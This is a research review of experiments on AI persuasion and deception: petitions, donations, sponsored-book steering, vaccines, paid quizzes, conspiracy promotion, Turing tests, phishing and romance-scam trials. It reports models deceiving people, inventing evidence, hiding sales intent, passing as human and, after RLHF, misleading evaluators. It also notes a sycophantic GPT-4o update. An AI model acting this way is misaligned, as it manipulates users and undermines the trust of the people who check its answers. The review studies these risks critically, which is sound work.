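This order does not follow general ability. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, although its developer, xAI, reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general progress has made models more persuasive, because an earlier experiment in a similar setting had found Claude 3.5 no better than campaign advertisements. Newer generations tend to be more persuasive, but a benchmark score is a poor guide to which current model will persuade best.

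Prompting a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. The information prompt helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. In August it had reduced GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter. If it also weakens GPT-5.4, the 2026 experiments may have understated how persuasive that model can be, since every model received the prompt.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Urging the listener to act, for example by signing a petition, was most strongly linked to it, but the model may suggest a petition because the listener has already been persuaded. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was rather than the number of claims the model made, so they don't directly contradict the British results.

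### Labels and warnings

Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels help people resist persuasion. Labels did not help in a study by Gallegos and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, but *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, cites work in which they did reduce the effect.

Telling people about the persuader's motives looks more promising. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

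*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against their initial view.

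People who saw the warning changed their views about 46% less than those who did not (confidence interval 33% to 58%). In the Grok experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, so it did not work just by making people distrust the technology.

The 46% reduction depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, and averaging in points instead gives a reduction of 2.1 across all the warnings, which suggests a reduction of roughly a quarter. Neither figure is exact, because the 8.4 has a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

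The study also had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Someone who answers 95 the first time will often give a less extreme answer the second time, even without being persuaded. Because the model argued against people's initial views, some of this drift would look like persuasion in both groups, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real effect than it appears to have. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

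A warning could also make people resist claims that are true. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning in conversations meant to correct false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. In those conversations, a listener who discounts half of what the model says may be worse off.

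## Whether persuasion changes what people do

Most of the persuasion experiments measured ratings. A listener can give a higher rating after a conversation without spending money or risking anything, and average ratings can rise without changing what anyone does. For example, if a hundred people go from strongly to mildly opposing a petition, none of them will sign it.

The election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland measured opinions and voting intentions, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In the American experiment, participants stated how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, Nature Asia reports. Because ballots are secret, the researchers could not check how anyone voted.

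### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

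To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign group behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They also gave participants chances to raise money for the group:

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
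| Chose the campaign group over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks to earn money for the group (out of 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The second experiment used some newer models, different prompts and two new petitions, so it is unclear why the effect on signing was larger. The clicking result is the weakest. Each click earned the group 3p, so the extra clicks were worth about 7p, and the effect is not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded.

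These effects are large, but the control group never discussed the petitions. A leaflet or a volunteer might also have persuaded many people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues report that their effects match or exceed those of many earlier experiments with canvassers and direct messages, though they caution that those experiments varied a lot.

### Why opinions and actions come apart

The prompts that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the March experiment, the researchers compared eight prompts. A prompt asking the model for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Getting participants to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine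 all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points.

The September experiment showed a similar pattern. The facts prompt increased support for the petition more than other prompts did (0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07), but it increased signing by nearly the same amount (12 points, compared with 13).

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared effects on opinions with effects on signing across whole conditions, and found no significant correlation. The coefficient was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight prompts. With so few data points, a fairly strong relationship remains possible. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 combinations, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight prompts. The comparison of prompts is more convincing because the researchers assigned prompts at random.

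The most likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Suppose a woman cares about ancient woodland but has never got round to signing anything, while her neighbour thinks the country needs houses more than trees. Facts may soften the neighbour's view without making him sign, whereas the woman is already convinced and may only need a suggestion to sign now. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had no room to rise, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

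Much of the effect on signing may therefore be more like that of a well-timed reminder than a convincing argument. Such an effect is useful to a campaign, but it is weak evidence that a model can get people to do something they resist.

### Raising money for charity

The petition experiments had no human persuaders. In the last of their four studies comparing models with people, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

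Because the bonus was £1, one percentage point equals one penny. Listeners who talked to Claude gave an average of 21.3p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The first figure is 3.2 times the second, which is the basis for the claim that AI was "more than 3x more effective".

The difference of 14.7p (confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p) is more reliable than the ratio. Both effects are measured against the same control group of only 341 people. If that group was unusually generous or ungenerous, both effects would be off by the same amount, which would change the ratio but not the difference. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. If Claude's lead stayed at 14.7p, it would be nearly 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the lower end of that range and just over twice as effective at the upper end.

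Most of Claude's 14.7p lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of listeners who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude. Since nobody could give more than £1, the additional donors can account for at most about 6p of the lead.

The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers for both empathy and the strength of its arguments. The study didn't test a model slowed to human typing speed, so it can't show whether Claude's lead depended on long, fast replies, as it did for opinions.

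In the September 2026 follow-up, about four and a half months after these conversations, the researchers gave the listeners another £1 and asked again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. Listeners who had talked to Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (confidence interval −2.2p to 5.0p).

The fading of persuasive effects matters less for donations than for opinions. A charity keeps the money from the first conversation, whereas a political campaign needs a voter's change of mind to last until election day. But a charity that wants regular donors would need a more lasting effect.

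### Steering shoppers

In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly made one in five of the books on offer "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways:

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
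|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

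People using a search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share to 61.2%. When the chatbot hid its intent, its persuasion was less effective and harder to detect.

The difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 400 people. Given the two groups' margins of error, the label could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points, or not at all.

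Disclosure had a clearer effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), where telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive purpose cut the average change in their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. The shoppers were also warned, so the difference may lie in what each group was deciding. Learning that a chatbot works for a campaign gives a voter a reason to distrust its arguments, but a reader who learns that a thriller is sponsored may still want to read one.

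The chatbots often steered people by making the other books sound worse. They described sponsored books at greater length, and gave the alternatives caveats or flat, brief descriptions. For example, a chatbot might call the sponsored novel gripping and perfect for someone who likes courtroom drama, and describe another as a legal story that some readers find slow. These two tactics were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book, but the models chose when to use them, so the link may not be causal.

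Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 in exchange for their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign that persuaded shoppers genuinely wanted the books they chose. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, and a choice they cared so little about should be easy to influence.

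When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points. The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the price instead, but nobody knew this when participants made their choices.

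The experiment had no human salesperson, so it doesn't show whether a bookseller who earns a commission would have done as well.

### Whether small stakes undermine the results

People gave up little in each of these cases. The donors gave away a windfall of at most a few pounds, the shoppers expected a free book, and the petitioners risked some unwanted email. People who agree to small requests like these may refuse larger ones.

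The petition team acknowledges that the actions were "relatively low-cost", and the donation team calls a £1 gift "consequential but low-stakes". Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that people weigh the cost more carefully when they make real purchases.

The low stakes are a stronger reason to doubt the size of the effects than to doubt the comparison with people. Claude and the canvassers both asked for £1, so low stakes alone don't explain why Claude raised more. But the extra 21% doesn't show that a model would have as large an effect on what people do with their savings.

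The September petition experiment provides a little evidence on how the effect changes with the stakes, because it randomly assigned participants bonuses of 50p, £1, £2 or £4. Conversations with a model increased donations by 8p overall and by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses. That is roughly 4% of the bonus in both cases, so the effect did not disappear as the sum grew. However, £4 is a small amount, and participants may give away a bonus more easily than their wages.

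AI persuasion remains mostly untested on higher-stakes actions, such as voting for a candidate, making large or regular donations, or buying electronics or financial products. Trials of vaccine chatbots come closer to testing a decision with serious consequences.

### Vaccinations and votes

Two trials tested whether chatbots could get parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to GPT-4o, official health leaflets or no message. The chatbot raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 12 points in its usual style and by 8 when it kept its replies short. The leaflets, a rough human baseline, raised it by 13.

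After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a statistically significant effect on intentions. Neither the chatbot nor the leaflets detectably increased reported vaccinations of children, but only 82 parents had reported one by then, too few to rule out a useful effect. For the chatbot in its usual style, the results are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds.

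The other trial found nearly the opposite. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents in Shanghai and Anhui province. Parents in half of the school classes got access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. In those classes, 7.1% of parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the others. Parents generally had to pay roughly $48 to $183 a dose, far more than any action cost in the British experiments.

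The chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate. More than 70% were already willing at the start, so it may have helped them act on an existing intention, as the models did with supporters of the petitions. The chatbot could explain where to get the vaccine and how to book. Nearly half of the parents with access to it consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of those without access.

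Most of the 7.1% were bookings that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed only 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. The organisers also sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders alone may have increased interest in the vaccine. A third group that received reminders without a chatbot would have shown how much the conversations added.

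There is even less evidence on votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot called BallotBot, which used the official voter guide to answer questions about the November 2024 referendums. Other voters used an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the measures, but had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or which way they voted. BallotBot was meant to inform voters, not persuade them, so a campaign's chatbot might have a different effect.

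## Experiments on deceiving people

Few of the experiments described so far tried to make people believe something false. Whether to subsidise buses and which novel to read are partly matters of opinion, so a listener who is persuaded by the model isn't necessarily mistaken. To study deception, researchers need a question whose answer they know and the listener doesn't.

A listener can be mistaken about the subject, as when someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia; about who is speaking, as when someone takes a chatbot for a nurse in Leeds; or about why the speaker wants something, as when someone clicks a link to track a parcel that doesn't exist. Models have caused all three kinds of mistake in experiments, and in some of those experiments people also tried to cause them.

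### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception with a quiz. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied summaries.) Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been told to argue for.

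The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. About a fifth worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so nearly all of these quiz takers got both honest and dishonest advice from the same partner. The researchers warned them that the partner could be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

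A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, but had no human persuaders of its own. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the people from the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both studies included. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader argued for:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
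|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| People, on the same kinds of question | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| People, on the same kinds of question | 89.8% | 28.2% |

Claude beat the human persuaders at both tasks. DeepSeek's lead was statistically significant only when it argued for wrong answers. The evidence for DeepSeek's lead is also weaker because quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or to a person, so the two groups may have differed in what they knew or how readily they took advice.

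Claude fooled people on fewer than 45.7% of the questions, because they would have got many of that 45.7% wrong anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone answered 29.8% of questions wrongly. Dishonest advice raised this to 44.9% when it came from Claude and to 37.6% when it came from a person. Claude therefore caused about 15 extra wrong answers per hundred questions, roughly twice as many as the human persuaders did.

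Honest advice had fewer answers to improve than dishonest advice had to spoil, since most answers were already right. Claude's honest advice eliminated about 41% of the mistakes people made alone, while its dishonest advice spoiled about 22% of their correct answers. For the human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, both Claude and the human persuaders found it easier to correct people than to mislead them.

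The published figures are slightly inconsistent. When a question has only two answers, following honest advice is the same as answering correctly. But when Claude gave honest advice, quiz takers followed it 88.6% of the time and answered only 82.4% of the questions correctly. Claude leads on both measures, so the ranking seems reliable, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

#### How the lead wore off

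Claude's overall lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, leaving about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. The human persuaders were as effective on the last question as on the first.

Nearly all of the decline came from dishonest advice. With each question, quiz takers became 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, but they did not become significantly less likely to accept its right ones. They seem to have learned from noticing when Claude was deceiving them. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For human persuaders, the same comparison showed almost no difference (59.1% compared with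 60.0%). We would expect a similar gap for both if people who notice deception were simply more knowledgeable and therefore harder to persuade.

This matters for repeated attempts to deceive the same person. Participants answered ten questions in one sitting, and half of the advice they received was false. A model that lied once in a hundred answers would give people far fewer chances to notice.

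The human persuaders were online workers, and many put in little effort. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and using such words was associated with greater success in changing answers. The workers were offered a bonus, but they were not skilled liars, and the study did not include anyone who deceives for a living, such as a professional poker player. The study shows that models from 2024 could mislead people better than paid amateurs.

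### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs that matter more than answers to quiz questions, which people can drop without embarrassment. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then talked, usually for five to ten minutes, to a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

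One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and gave invented evidence, and the participant's certainty rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's supporting claims that an automatic fact-check rated false when it was promoting a theory:

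| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

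The researchers' instructions allowed the models to invent evidence, except where they required true claims. The three newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote about twice as much, and the people who talked to them were about 12 years younger on average than those who talked to the standard GPT-4o. So the increase is not all due to better arguments.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused the task. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The other three newer models attempted the task in at least 88% of conversations, so whether a model will spread falsehoods on request depends on how its developer trained it as well as how capable it is.

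#### Misleading with true statements

The models that lied most were not the most convincing. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet it raised belief at least as much. This fits the results of the British political experiments, where false claims were no more persuasive and listeners rarely noticed them.

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its effect on belief by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by selecting true statements and leaving out their context. For example, a model could point out that cloud seeding is real and that the American military tried it during the Vietnam War, then leave the reader to conclude that aircraft are spraying chemicals today. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately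 would pass both, just as checking a summary claim by claim can miss that it misleads as a whole.

#### Whether the truth has an advantage

On average, standard GPT-4o was about as effective at arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Participants rated its arguments as stronger, and found it more collaborative, when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. They had picked theories that they found partly credible, so arguing against one also meant questioning their judgement.

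The truth had some advantages that the averages don't show. In the study with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. People were also more careful about what they would repeat in public. The share of participants willing to post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the newer models argued against it, but rose by only 8.8 points when Claude argued for it, although Claude had changed beliefs more in that direction.

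The posts were imaginary, so participants risked nothing by saying they would share them. The study also had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. A more important gap for judging whether AI can outsmart people is that no human tried to promote the theories, and a skilled conspiracy podcaster might have done as well as Claude or better.

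#### The earlier debunking study and its correction

The experiment builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*. The 20% reduction in belief mentioned earlier lasted at least two months, and the model did not need to invent anything to achieve this. According to Scimex, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false.

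*Science* has since attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and the reduction is still about 20%.

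Other evidence suggests that the finding is sound. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested theories too new to have ready-made rebuttals. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and again shortly after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they had a chatbot talk to people who suspected a conspiracy. The chatbot countered these theories too, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

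The 2024 study recruited believers, while the 2026 study recruited undecided people. The 2026 study shows that a model can push an undecided person towards a false theory, but not that it can convert someone who firmly rejects one.

### Training on human approval

In both the quiz and the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the models to mislead. A model might also learn to mislead people without being told to, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both.

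*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, with three to ten minutes for each. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people marked as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by about 18 on programming problems.

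Someone with an hour to test a program would catch more faults than the study's time limit allowed. The study also used models that are small by current standards. It is evidence that approval is a flawed training target, but it doesn't show that models mislead better than people do, because it had no human writers trying to pass off wrong answers.

In April 2025 a related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattering users is different from convincing them that faulty code works, but a model can get good ratings either way without giving good answers.

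### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a person questions two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and tries to identify the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. The questioner held two text chats side by side for up to five minutes before choosing. If questioners couldn't tell the difference, each partner would be judged human in half of the games.

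This three-way format is harder for a machine than a chat with one partner, because the questioner can compare the machine's answers directly with a person's and knows that exactly one partner is human. In an earlier test with one partner at a time, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but some of them may have tended to call every partner human.

Questioners picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, which was not significantly different from half. They picked GPT-4o, included as a weaker comparison, in 21%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. ELIZA's result shows that questioners could usually, but not always, spot a bad imitation.

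#### What the persona prompt did

GPT-4.5 and Llama achieved these results only with a persona prompt, which told them to play a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%, even though they still had instructions to convince the questioner that they were human.

Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and chose the best combinations, as anyone who wanted to deceive people would. But the deception was partly the work of the people who wrote the character.

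The character worked partly because most questioners made small talk, and their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. They did better when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Their verdicts were also more accurate when the reason was that a partner didn't know something an AI would know. To pass as human, a model has to hide some of its ability, which is a different skill from answering hard questions.

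#### Five minutes and longer

The median game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes, so the model had to do very little to keep up the lie. It didn't have to remember personal details it had made up days earlier, explain why it couldn't make a phone call, or produce a friend who knew it. On the other hand, the questioners knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. Most people who meet a stranger online aren't looking for a machine.

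Passing for human doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested with 955 people whether it mattered that the debunker was an AI. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the change in belief did not depend on whether people took the AI for a person or a machine. A model's identity may hardly matter when its case rests on facts, though it matters more when the model is a listener offering friendship.

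### False pretexts

In an ordinary scam, the victim misunderstands what a request is for. The shopping chatbots that concealed that they were meant to sell sponsored books used a mild form of this deception. Researchers have tested stronger forms with single deceptive emails and with conversations that build trust over days.

#### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a message from a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent harmless versions to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link. When the emails were tailored to the recipient, 54% clicked on those written by human experts, 54% on those written by an automated system built on language models, and 56% on those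 written by the same system with human help.

The tie between the experts and the models is not very informative, because each group had only about 25 people. The margin of error on each figure is about 20 percentage points, so either could have had a substantial lead. Emails from both were still much more effective than a generic email. Clicking a link also takes little effort, and many people who open a suspicious link would stop when asked for a password.

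The models tested are now old, and a current model might write better emails. But the human experts had already got more than half of the readers to click, so an attacker would gain more by sending many more tailored emails at the same cost.

#### A week of conversation

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could keep up a false identity for longer and make use of the trust it earned. They modelled the experiment on romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends someone online over weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. Participants agreed to text two people for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One of the two was actually a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

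On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Among the 22 people who finished, 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human partner. They also reported more trust in the model overall (p = 0.007), especially emotional trust. One described their partner as a very good listener who was interested in everything they said. Participants sent most of their messages to the model.

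The percentages represent about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human partner's. Every participant had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, but 0.18 if none of them did. The model also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

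The human baseline was also modest. The human partners were recruits from a university who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, and that many are victims of forced labour who desperately need to succeed. A person with other work to do may also answer less often or with less enthusiasm than a program that is always available, which is a real advantage for a model but doesn't make it more skilled at deception.

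The trust scores are more convincing than the app result, because they use several questions and more of the available information. Together with the Turing tests, they suggest that models can pass as a pleasant acquaintance for days, not just minutes. However, some participants briefly doubted that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much.

### What ethics rules leave untested

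Gressel and colleagues' ethics board approved their experiment on the condition that it was no riskier than everyday online messaging. The conversations had to stay platonic, and the participants could not lose money. An experiment under these conditions can measure trust and small favours, but not success at getting money from the victim, which is the step that makes a romance scam harmful. Fraudsters told the researchers that they leave that step to their most senior people, because it takes improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions. Nobody has tested whether a model can do it as well as they do.

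The rules also affect who takes part. Scammers look for people who are lonely, trusting and well off, but the researchers screened out anyone in severe distress and watched the conversations for signs of trouble. The people most likely to fall for a scam may therefore be missing from the results. Other conditions probably make deception look easier than it is. Participants had agreed to talk to their partners every day, while most targets of a real scam never answer the first message.

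Correcting participants' beliefs also limits what these experiments can show. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who heard false claims learned immediately afterwards that the model might have misled them, and then had a conversation that rebutted those claims. The corrections worked well, and with the safeguard-free GPT-4o, belief ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. But they prevented researchers from finding out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The 2024 study could follow its participants for two months because it had left them with more accurate beliefs, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers leave people with false ones for that long. The success of the corrections also doesn't show what would happen outside an experiment, where victims may never learn that anyone has lied to them.

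Asking for consent also makes people more wary. In the conspiracy study, researchers told participants in advance that some information might be inaccurate, and the quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not help. The researchers in Zurich who ran fake Reddit accounts avoided this problem by not asking for consent, so the people their model misled could not refuse to take part.

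## Persuasion outside experiments

Most participants in the experiments described so far had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation, and researchers usually paid them. A campaign has to get people's attention first. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it.

Suppose a campaign sends a thousand voters a link to a chatbot that wins over one in ten of the people who talk to it. If 20 voters start a conversation, the campaign gains two votes. It would gain two more if the chatbot were twice as persuasive, or if 40 voters started a conversation.

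### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They began with two experiments on the second step. In the first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a person.

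The second experiment covered three issues and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better, and the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

The researchers then worked out what it would cost to reach people. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first without pay and then for $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

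| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

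The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If both kept 14% of their effect, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot roughly $340 to $530.

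There are reasons to discount the advertisement's effect more heavily than the chatbot's. Campaign contact often has very little effect in field studies, experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and someone typing to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the chatbot loses none of its effect outside the experiment may overstate how well it persuades, since people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage with it than those recruited through Meta.

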